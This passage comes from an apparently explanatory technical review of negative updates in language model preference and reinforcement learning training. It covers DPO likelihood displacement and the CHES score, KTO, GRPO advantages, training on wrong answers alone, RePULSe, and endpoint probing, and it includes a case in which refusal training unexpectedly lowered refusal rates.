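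If the features stayed fixed, the probability of "No" could not fall. Razin and colleagues prove this for a single one-token pair, which matches the earlier arithmetic, where "Canberra" gained probability when paired with "Sydney". They conclude that the squeezing effect, the tendency of negative updates to favour the likeliest output, does not fully explain displacement. Squeezing may still contribute in longer answers, where the upward and downward pushes no longer cancel after the first word that differs.

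### Measuring similarity with the CHES score

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues turned their theory into a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. The model computes a list of features at every position in an answer. Adding these lists over all positions gives one vector for the chosen answer, C, and one for the rejected answer, R. The score is

CHES = C·R − C·C.

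The first term, C·R, stands for how much the downward push on the rejected answer also lowers the chosen answer. The second, C·C, stands for how strongly the upward push on the chosen answer raises it. A high score therefore predicts that the chosen answer will become less likely. The formula simplifies the theory, which multiplies each pair of positions by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to 1 after finding that about 69% of them were positive.

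The score depends on length as well as content. If C is (3, 1) and R is (1, 3), the score is 6 − 10, or −4. Doubling the length of the rejected answer with more of the same content would make R (2, 6) and raise the score to 12 − 10, or 2. In real pairs with high scores, the rejected answer was indeed often longer.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took a group of 512 pairs at each of five points from the lowest score to the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores showed more displacement in all the models. Chosen answers became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones.

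Two other measures of similarity failed this test, one that counted the edits needed to turn one answer into the other and one that compared only the final features. Similar wording is therefore a poor predictor of which pairs will cause trouble, so a developer who wants to find them has to run the model over the dataset once.

Other pairs in the dataset can further lower the probability of a chosen answer. This can happen when one pair rejects the answer that another prefers. Razin and colleagues also prove that a pair can lower the probability of the chosen answer to a different prompt without contradicting it, for example by shifting probability on that prompt towards the pair's own chosen answer.

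### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Displacement did the most harm when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. The models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already refused most such requests. Each model wrote two answers to each of about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, so the data was on-policy. A second model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them.

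After DPO training meant to teach only refusal, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the negative updates lowered the probability of a refusal that was only slightly worse than the other. This is the "No" and "Never" experiment on a larger scale. Choosing randomly between answers of the same kind gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings were not the cause. Refusal rates fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs of harmful answers.

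Razin and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which left fewer than 20 pairs per model. Refusal rates then rose above their starting level instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again, so most of the data was harmful, at least with this loss.

DPO also worked without displacement on a separate human-labeled dataset that paired refusals with harmful answers written by a variety of models. The two answers in each pair were off-policy but clearly different, whereas two samples from the same model are often similar.

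A higher refusal rate alone doesn't show that the filtered training produced a better assistant, since a model that refused every request would score 100%. Razin and colleagues did not try to preserve helpfulness in this experiment. They don't claim that DPO usually fails in this way. Many developers have used it to improve general instruction following, where a question has many acceptable answers and displacement is often harmless. In mathematics few answers are correct, so almost any displacement is harmful. Razin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which DPO lowered mathematics and reasoning scores.

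### Anchoring the chosen answer

Limiting the size of the gap doesn't prevent displacement. A loss called IPO penalises the squared distance between the gap's growth and a fixed target, so it stops widening the gap once the target is reached. Razin and colleagues still found similar displacement with IPO, because the loss sets a target only for the gap, not for the probability of either answer.

The usual repair is an anchor, a second term that applies ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the chosen answer. The loss becomes

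DPO loss − λ log p(chosen),

where λ sets the anchor's strength. In the earlier example, all three outcomes had a DPO loss of 0.40. With λ at 0.1, the total is 1.60 if both answers fall, 1.20 if the chosen answer rises to −8, and 0.70 if it rises to −3. Training now favours the outcomes in which the chosen answer gains.

The anchor adds a penalty for displacement but does not rule it out. The total loss starts at 1.69, and making both answers less likely would still reduce it unless λ is above about 0.145, a threshold that differs from pair to pair. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the anchor never pushes the chosen answer's probability down, but that the spillover from the rejected answer can exceed the anchor's upward push.

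DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, switches the anchor on only when it is needed. It replaces a − b in the DPO loss with

a − b − λ × max(0, −a).

The extra term is zero while the chosen answer is at or above its starting probability. Below that level, the upward push on the chosen answer becomes 1 + λ times the downward push on the rejected one. In the example where both answers fall, a is −2 and b is −9. With λ at 5, the expression drops from 7 to −3 and the loss rises to 0.85, higher than at the start. An ordinary anchor keeps raising the chosen answer's probability throughout training, but this term stops acting once the probability is back at its starting level.

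In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate further. Razin and colleagues take this as a reason to choose pairs with more distinct responses instead of repairing the loss. Filtering is only possible, though, if the dataset contains enough such pairs.

An anchor also doesn't guarantee a better model overall. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer and uses no reference model. ORPO scored higher on one of four benchmarks and lower on the other three. They also tested SLiC, which combines a supervised term with a preference loss that stops at a fixed gap. SLiC didn't beat DPO at any size from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, though the difference was significant only at 13 billion and above. Both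 methods differ from DPO in more than the anchor, so these results are weak evidence against anchors.

### KTO and answers marked good or bad

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh and colleagues, is the commonly used method closest to negative fine-tuning. Each training example has a prompt, a single answer and a label of good or bad. A user's thumbs-down can serve as the "bad" label, and nobody has to write or find a better answer to the same prompt.

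The method takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge risky outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point, and each additional gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. KTO applies a curve of this kind to r, the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The losses are

good answer: λ_D × (1 − sigmoid(β(r − z)))

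bad answer: λ_U × sigmoid(β(r − z)).

λ_D and λ_U weight the good and bad examples, respectively, and z is the reference point. Each loss lies between zero and its weight, so neither can grow without limit.

Each answer's update is a supervised fine-tuning or gradient ascent update multiplied by λβs(1 − s), where s is sigmoid(β(r − z)). This factor is largest when r equals z and shrinks as r moves away from z in either direction. With β at 0.1 and z at zero, the update on a bad answer still has 89% of its initial strength when the answer's probability has fallen to a thousandth of its initial value, and 12% when the probability has fallen by a factor of 10¹⁵.

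Unlike NPO, KTO also weakens the push away from a bad answer when that answer has become much more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against noisy feedback. An answer that keeps gaining probability despite its bad label may be mislabeled, and KTO in effect ignores it. But KTO can also ignore a real mistake that is hard to unlearn, in which case they suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

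The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model and its frozen copy. To save compute, the software matches each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the change in log-probability over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If the model makes good answers more likely by making all text of that style more likely, z rises too and the loss barely improves. But training doesn't compute a gradient through z, so z only changes how strongly each example pushes the model and doesn't pull the model back towards the frozen copy.

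Displacement can also occur in KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, good and bad answers both lose probability, when ideally only the bad ones should.

### How KTO performed

For the main comparison, Ethayarajh and colleagues started with a version of Mistral-7B that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. They trained it for one pass through UltraFeedback, splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad example for KTO. The benchmarks cover school mathematics (GSM8K), a mix of difficult reasoning tasks (BBH), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

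| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| KTO, half weight on good answers | 47.0 | 30.5 | 57.4 | 32.2 |
| KTO without saturation | 42.0 | 6.1 | 57.3 | 28.8 |

KTO beat DPO on all four benchmarks. The researchers then kept only one answer from each pair, which halved the data and removed any direct comparison between answers. KTO still beat DPO on three benchmarks and was 0.2 points behind on MMLU, so paired feedback is evidently not essential. In other comparisons, KTO alone beat DPO alone on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on Pythia models. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better when the preference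 data has little noise and few contradictions.

The last row shows KTO without the fading push. Replacing the sigmoid curve with a straight line turns KTO into ordinary supervised fine-tuning on good answers plus gradient ascent on bad ones, at equal strength. The BBH score collapsed to 6.1, but GSM8K stayed above its starting level. In another test of open-ended answers, the model scored 10.3%, against 12.5% with standard KTO and 6.4% before either kind of training. One pass of gradient ascent did not ruin the model when every bad answer came with a good one, but it did serious damage that most of the benchmarks would have missed.

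Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a much cruder signal than a learned reward. They gave every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1, then trained on these with an offline version of PPO, a reinforcement learning method. This matched DPO's results on every model except the largest, Llama-30B. Their loss stops pushing a token down once its probability has fallen to a quarter of its original value. They conclude that the form of the loss may matter more than the detail in the feedback.

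### How few good answers KTO needs

A developer with a log of complaints may have far more bad examples than good ones. To simulate this, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded a growing share of the good answers before training Llama-7B. With 90% of them gone, leaving one good answer for every ten bad ones, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set of pairs, as judged by GPT-4.

However, the good answers provided most of the training signal. The researchers raised the weight on each good answer to 13.33 and left the weight on each bad answer at 1. With ten bad answers for every good one, the good answers had 57% of the total weight. The experiment shows that a few good answers can substitute for many, but it doesn't show that a model can learn mainly from bad ones.

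Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. In the table, with equal numbers of each, halving the weight on good answers lowered BBH from 52.6 to 30.5, well below the score before training, although HumanEval rose slightly. Doubling the weight on good answers also lowered BBH, to 45.3. The researchers suggest that putting more weight on bad examples might help with tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing excellent ones.

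KTO is also useful for other kinds of model because it works with unpaired and unbalanced feedback. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it one token at a time.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained with KTO on good examples alone and got results similar to those of supervised fine-tuning. They report no run on bad examples alone. In such a run, z would probably stay at or near zero, because training would lower the probability of nearly everything in the batch. KTO would then reduce to a loss much like NPO. Its gradient would shrink as the bad examples became less likely, and nothing in the loss would keep the model's other answers from changing.

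## Negative updates in reinforcement learning

Training on wrong answers alone has come closer to working as a general method in reinforcement learning than anywhere else. The model produces the wrong answers itself, usually just before each update, and this seems to matter more than the form of the loss.

### The policy gradient and the advantage

REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods, takes a supervised fine-tuning step on each answer the model gives, multiplied by the answer's advantage:

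A = r − b,

where r is the answer's score, called the reward, and b is the baseline. A negative advantage turns the step into gradient ascent. Averaged over many samples, these steps follow the policy gradient, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model in training.)

Methods differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead samples several answers to the same prompt and computes

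A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The table gives the advantages for a group of eight answers when right answers have a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0.

| Right answers in the group | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

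*Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen et al., 2026) proves that the advantages in a GRPO group always add up to zero, so the right and wrong answers have equal total weight. In a group of eight, a lone mistake on an easy question gets seven times the push of a mistake on a question the model nearly always gets wrong. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. GRPO therefore routinely makes negative updates, but never from a prompt's bad answers alone.

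Every token in an answer shares the answer's advantage, so the correct steps in a wrong solution receive the same penalty as the error.

### Why fresh samples help

Suppose training penalised every answer the model gave, right or wrong, with equal strength. Common answers would receive more penalties than rare ones, but they would also gain the most whenever another answer received one. For fresh samples, these effects cancel exactly on average. The gradient of log p(y) is the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y), so its average over the model's own outputs is

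sum of p(y) × (gradient of log p(y)) = sum of (gradient of p(y)) = gradient of 1 = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the weights are.

With fresh samples and no other adjustments, adding the same amount to every reward does not change the average update. For example, scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 trains only on the right ones, and scoring them 0 and −1 trains only on the wrong ones, but both schemes give the same update on average.

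To check this, the next table lists the average change in each logit per sampled answer for the model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.70 as the capital of Australia. The step size is 1. The last column uses a fixed dataset in which the three wrong answers appear equally often.

| Next token | Probability | Reward "Canberra" only, fresh samples | Penalise wrong answers only, fresh samples | Penalise wrong answers only, fixed data |
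|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.70 | −0.140 | −0.140 | +0.367 |
| Canberra | 0.20 | +0.160 | +0.160 | +0.200 |
| Melbourne | 0.09 | −0.018 | −0.018 | −0.243 |
| Perth | 0.01 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.323 |

Penalising wrong answers freshly sampled from the model raises the probability of the right answer. When the penalised answers come from a fixed dataset instead, the probability of "Sydney" rises most, because "Sydney" makes up 70% of the model's own answers but only a third of the penalised ones.

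In general, a uniform penalty on fixed data changes each logit by the token's probability under the model minus its frequency in the data. As the model moves away from the data, this difference grows, which makes the next step larger. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes the same problem for whole answers. Penalizing answers from another model trains the model to be as different as possible from that other model, and without safeguards this drives logits towards minus infinity.

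Fresh sampling also weakens the push on an answer as it becomes rare. Each time the model samples an answer that has probability p, gradient ascent lowers that answer's logit by 1 − p. The model samples the answer a fraction p of the time, so the average push is p(1 − p), the same gentler push that comes from minimising the answer's probability instead of its logarithm. The push also fades in unlikelihood training, but there the fading comes from the loss rather than from sampling.

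These results concern averages, but a real batch contains only a few answers per prompt. Long answers contain some unlikely tokens, even when the model has just written the answers itself. If the model gives unlikely tokens a combined probability of 1% at each of a thousand positions, an answer will contain about ten of them. Penalizing any one of them can still squeeze probability towards the most likely token.

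### What clipping does

PPO and GRPO often take several steps on one batch of answers, so by the later steps the answers come from a slightly older version of the model. The software therefore tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. Clipping removes a token from the update once this ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction. In the rule Yu and colleagues give, that means above 1 + ε for a token with a positive advantage and below 1 − ε for one with a negative advantage.

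With ε at 0.2, a bad token that had a probability of 0.50 is no longer pushed down by its own penalty once its probability falls below 0.40. If its probability has risen instead, the penalty grows, because it is multiplied by the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

The limit applies to each batch separately, and each new batch starts from the updated probability, so ten batches could take the token from 0.50 to about 0.05. NPO's weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen since training began. *ASymPO* (2026) argues that clipping and the shared starting probabilities also keep the positive and negative parts of the loss in balance. In asynchronous training without those starting probabilities, the two parts can become unbalanced and make training unstable.

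### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the effects of rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones separately. They used two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, and 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Each model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program marked them right or wrong. They then trained one copy of the model only to make its right answers more likely, and another only to make its wrong answers less likely. They trained other copies on both right and wrong answers, using the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO or GRPO.

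The tests measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k for large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, it scores 50% at every k. If it instead has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is still 50%, but its pass@8 is 99.6%.

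Qwen3-4B has a "thinking mode" in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues switched this mode off during training and testing. The table compares the trained models' performance on MATH with that of the original model in thinking mode.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, thinking mode | 94.5% | 97.8% |
| Trained on wrong answers only | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| Trained with GRPO | 93.9% | 98.2% |

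Training on right answers alone did not improve this model, and it significantly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23, another set of competition problems. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for k above 8. The copy trained on wrong answers had a pass@1 comparable to the other methods and generally the best pass@256. Its predictions also stayed almost as varied as the original model's.

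Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how each kind of update redistributes probability. A positive update takes probability from every solution other than the one it reinforces, including correct ones, while a negative update moves probability from the penalized solution to the alternatives. This describes single updates correctly but cannot fully explain the results, because the two kinds of training have the same average update when the samples are fresh.

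The difference must arise because real training departs from that ideal, and noise is one likely departure. If a model is right 90% of the time, training on right answers adds up many large pushes that mostly cancel, whereas training on wrong answers adds up far fewer. The noise left over from positive updates also makes the model more likely to repeat whichever solutions it happened to sample. Zhu and colleagues also split each batch into smaller parts for successive updates, so some answers came from a slightly older version of the model.

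The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training on a stored collection of bad answers would work. The model kept producing new mistakes for the program to mark, and penalising them was close to indirectly rewarding its right answers. It could also draw on reasoning ability it already had in thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues conclude that negative updates refine existing knowledge rather than introduce new behaviour.

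They also propose a compromise, Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps the positive updates but makes them weaker than the negative ones. *AGPO* (2026) gives the formula with a weight of λ for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. Yu and colleagues tested this method independently on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
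|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 96.3% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 40.6% | 100.0% |
| GRPO | 76.5% | 95.0% | 10.3% | 46.7% | 59.2% | 92.5% |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

Weighted-REINFORCE matched or slightly beat GRPO on the first attempt and outperformed it with many attempts. The largest gain, ten percentage points on AIME 2025, amounts to three problems.

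### Right answers that lose probability

Negative updates can keep right answers from becoming much more likely, even when the samples are fresh. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied one GRPO update for a single question, measured how it changed the log-probability of the model's right answers, and restored the original weights before the next question. They tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using only questions for which the model gave both right and wrong answers. Many right answers became only slightly more likely, and some became less likely. In the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this happened on a significant share of the questions.

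To find the cause, Deng and colleagues set all negative advantages to zero. On many of the affected questions, the right answers then gained several times as much. On some others they gained less, so the negative updates had been helping there.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score was 1.3% lower after a full training run without negative updates than after one with GRPO. Making the sampled right answers as likely as possible is evidently not the same as making the model better at new problems.

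The wrong answers to the affected questions were often nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. Penalising every token in such an answer also penalises the reasoning it shares with right answers. This theory resembles the explanation of displacement in DPO, in which the damage depends on how similar the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers are.

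Deng and colleagues' remedy reduces the penalty on tokens in a wrong answer when penalizing them would most lower the probability of right answers. These tokens often matched key reasoning steps in the right answers. Models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters did better on mathematics tests with this change than with GRPO alone. GRPO makes it easy to compare wrong answers with right ones, because each group with mixed results already contains right answers to the same question.

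### Stale answers and unequal weights

Training on older answers is simpler to implement and makes better use of the data, but it often gives a worse model. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studied how strongly such training should penalise bad answers. It uses the advantage r − V, where r is the reward and V is an adjustable baseline. The table gives the weights for a reward of 1 or 0.

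| Baseline V | Weight on right answers | Weight on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

On fresh answers, all four rows give the same average update. On older answers, the updates range from supervised fine-tuning on right answers to gradient ascent on wrong ones. Arnal and colleagues prove that training improves the model as long as V is no higher than the expected reward. If half the answers are right, this guarantee covers the first three rows but not the last. They conclude that training on fresh answers can safely use both rewards and penalties, while training on older answers benefits from giving rewards more weight. Experiments on a simple decision problem and on language models supported this conclusion.

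Lowering V by some amount adds the same amount to every answer's weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) point out that this is equivalent to adding supervised fine-tuning on all the older answers, including the wrong ones. This imitation counteracts the penalties' tendency to push the model away from its data.

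The benefit is uneven. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared a version of this method with GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks, using stale answers. The method scored higher than GRPO on average (48.4 versus 46.4) and on MATH500 (79.2 versus 70.2). But it scored lower on all three sets of American competition problems, including AMC23 (58.8 versus 63.3).

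*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* makes the broader objection that stopping early, adjusting the baseline and adding a KL penalty all work by partly or fully ignoring the bad answers, which limits how much the model can learn from them.

### Collapse and lost diversity

To test the effect of negative updates outweighing positive ones, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but divided every positive advantage by ten. The model's pass@k was consistently higher than with ordinary GRPO, and at k = 256 it matched the original model's. Multiplying the positive advantages by ten instead made answers much less varied, and at large k, pass@k was lower than with ordinary GRPO on two of the three benchmarks.

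However, the runs dominated by negative updates were unreliable. Of two runs with identical settings, one stayed fairly stable and the other collapsed after about step 78, so a developer could not have predicted the collapse from the settings. In the collapsed run, the number of problems on which the model gave no right answer began to swing widely and eventually exceeded 110. One collapse is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens, and Zhu and colleagues trained the same model on wrong answers alone with good results.

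Yu and colleagues' explanation treats each complete answer as one option with its own logit. If C is the sum of the advantages in a group, the logit of any answer changes in proportion to

(its own advantage, if sampled) − C × (its probability).

In ordinary GRPO, C is zero, so the update does not directly push answers outside the sample up or down. When the positive advantages are smaller, C is negative, and the update boosts every answer in proportion to its probability. This may help the model discover right answers it had not yet sampled, but it also boosts wrong answers the model already favours.

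Suppose a group has four right answers with advantages of 0.1 and four wrong ones with advantages of −1, so C is −3.6. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.4 that appears only once in the group loses 1 from its own penalty but gains 1.44 from the boost, so its logit rises. Normally it would appear about three times in eight samples and lose 3, so its logit would fall. The rise depends on the answer being sampled less often than expected, which would fit with one run collapsing and the other not.

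Their remedy multiplies positive advantages by the batch's average reward, so that they return to full strength as the model improves. On MATH, this change raised GRPO's pass@1 from 76.5% to 77.6% and its pass@256 from 95.0% to 97.0%. When Yu and colleagues only made the model's outputs more random, to about the level seen in the runs dominated by negative updates, the model did worse than with ordinary GRPO.

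In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame negative updates for lost diversity. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions and measured pass@128 on AIME 2025 every 100 steps. Pass@128 did not rise steadily in any run, which they attribute to the squeezing effect of penalties on unlikely answers.

The SPS method alternates GRPO with phases in which the model imitates its own earlier answers, especially those it gives a low probability. On BRUMO, a set of olympiad problems, SPS raised the pass@128 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 63.3%, ten points above GRPO.

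A GRPO run mixes positive and negative updates, so either could be causing flat pass@128 scores. Experiments that separate the two mostly suggest that the positive updates are responsible. Diversity fell fastest when Zhu and colleagues trained on right answers alone and when Yu and colleagues strengthened the positive advantages. Squeezing probably contributes when penalties fall on unlikely tokens, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause.

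### Seeking out bad outputs

In training on fresh samples, the push against an undesired output weakens as that output becomes rarer. This makes the training safer, but it is a drawback when even rare failures matter. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that a failure that occurs once in a million answers is still a large risk for a system that handles billions of queries. Ordinary reinforcement learning almost never samples such an answer, so it almost never penalises it directly.

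Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce outputs with low rewards. The main model undergoes ordinary REINFORCE on its own answers and, at the same time, gradient ascent on these bad outputs, with an adjustable weight. The second model aims at a distribution proportional to

p(y) × exp(−β r(y)),

where p(y) is the output's probability under the main model, r(y) is its reward, and β controls the preference for low rewards. The first factor keeps the search on outputs that the main model might actually produce. The second model only approximates this distribution, so the software gives more weight to samples that fit it better.

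Suppose one bad output has a reward of −5 and a probability of 0.01, while all other outputs have a reward of 5. With β at 1, the bad output makes up 99.6% of the target distribution, so nearly every penalty falls on it. Once its probability drops to one in a million, it makes up about 2%. The target is then almost the same as the main model's distribution, so most of the penalty cancels by the zero-average identity. The push on the bad output still fades, but much later than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

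Zhao and colleagues first trained DistilGPT2, a small model, to continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. Because the outputs were so short, they could calculate the total probability of a list of mostly swear words. PPO and REINFORCE reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

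The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with answers of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts mixed ordinary requests with ones designed to provoke harmful answers. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below a strict threshold. RePULSe generates samples from two models, which roughly doubles the computation. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model.

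RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs than the alternatives, including a version that looked for bad outputs only among the main model's samples. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only at low rates of bad outputs. RePULSe also seemed to make the models more resistant to an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a prompt, though this test used only ten prompts.

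These results come from small models that had nearly finished improving. With a weaker KL penalty, the models could improve for longer, and RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods trained for twice as many passes through the data. The same reward model guided training and classified outputs as bad, so the tests could miss any harm it failed to detect. A capable second model would also be dangerous if stolen or released, since its purpose is to produce bad outputs.

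### Whether negative updates steer towards better answers

A common explanation is that negative updates guide the model towards better alternatives, because the probability they remove goes to answers the model already favours. Wang and colleagues used a method they call endpoint probing to test whether this guidance persists over a whole training run.

The endpoints are the fully trained model's answers to prompts that it had not seen in training. At earlier checkpoints, Wang and colleagues calculated the score

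(gradient of the loss on the endpoints) · (gradient of the training loss),

where the dot is the dot product. A positive score means that a small training step makes the endpoints more likely, and a negative score means that it makes them less likely. Gradients add up, so the positive and negative parts of the training loss can each have their own score. The scores closely matched the actual effects of single steps in the DPO and PPO runs where Wang and colleagues checked them.

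| Method | Positive part | Negative part | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | Towards endpoints | Towards endpoints |
| DPO, prompts from the same dataset | Towards | No clear pull towards them | Towards |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | Towards, later away | Away, later towards | Towards |
| PPO | Towards | Away | Near zero, slightly away |
| GRPO | Towards | Mostly away | Varies around zero |

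The NPO result agrees with the common explanation but is a weak test of it. NPO has only negative updates, so any run that moves in a fairly constant direction will tend to score positively. An endpoint is also just the model's final output, so a run that ended in repetitive text would have repetitive endpoints.

DPO shows more clearly why the score does not measure quality. Wang and colleagues removed each part while its score on endpoints from another dataset was negative, and each removal made the model's answers worse. An update can therefore move the model away from its final answers and still improve them, perhaps by keeping the other part from going too far.

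The PPO and GRPO results count against the view that negative updates have a steady direction of their own. Wang and colleagues interpret the opposing scores as a sign that negative updates keep other answers possible. In the PPO run they examined most closely, the whole update was substantial but nearly perpendicular to the direction of the endpoints.

Reinforcement learning does not always produce these opposing scores. If rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, the zero-average identity implies that the positive and negative parts point in the same direction on average over fresh samples. The PPO runs used graded rewards from a reward model, and all the runs had limited samples, so either could have contributed to the opposition. Wang and colleagues also did not examine reinforcement learning on wrong answers alone, the case in which Zhu and colleagues had argued that negative updates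 guide the model to better answers.

Wang and colleagues also used their findings to develop a version of DPO that starts with only the positive half of the loss and gradually shifts to only the negative half. It beat standard DPO on every model they tested, the largest of which was Llama3-8B. Even when the final phase uses only negative updates, it follows training on good answers, and the size of each update still depends on how far the preferred answer is ahead of the rejected one.

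## Learning from bad examples without pushing them down

A developer can also use bad answers without negative updates. The developer can label them and train on them as ordinary targets, rewrite them into good ones, or train a second set of weights on them for comparison. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a model can learn from a bad answer.

### What a bad answer rules out

If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible 20-token answers. Suppose only one is right and each is equally likely to be it. A good example would then show the model which answer to imitate, supplying about 332 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 10¹⁰⁰), whereas a bad example would rule out just one answer, supplying about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ bits.

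A pretrained model starts from a better position, because it already gives almost no probability to nearly all of these sequences. If it gives an answer a probability of p, learning that the answer is right provides −log₂ p bits, and learning that it is wrong provides −log₂(1 − p). For example, a model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.70 as the capital of Australia, "Canberra" 0.20, "Melbourne" 0.09 and "Perth" 0.01. Learning that "Canberra" is right provides 2.3 bits. Learning that "Sydney" is wrong provides 1.7 bits, compared with 0.14 for "Melbourne" and 0.014 for "Perth". Here a bad example provides three-quarters as much information as a good one if it is the model's most likely mistake, and almost none if the model would hardly ever have made it.

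This treats the model's probabilities as beliefs about which answer is right, which is only roughly true. It also covers only one question, while training is meant to improve the answers to other questions.

### Likra and the value of near-misses

Hamdan and Yuret measured that wider effect with the paired models described earlier, a design they call Likra (for likelihood ratio). For each of the 6,615 training questions, they picked one of the incorrect options at random as the wrong answer. On new questions, Likra divides each option's probability under the model trained on right answers by its probability under the model trained on wrong answers, then chooses the option with the highest ratio.

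One question asks which of sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water is a compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model trained on right answers gives "salt water" a probability of 0.05 and "table salt" 0.04, so it would choose wrongly on its own. If the model trained on wrong answers gives them 0.10 and 0.02, dividing the first model's probabilities by the second's gives 0.5 for "salt water" and 2 for "table salt", so Likra chooses "table salt".

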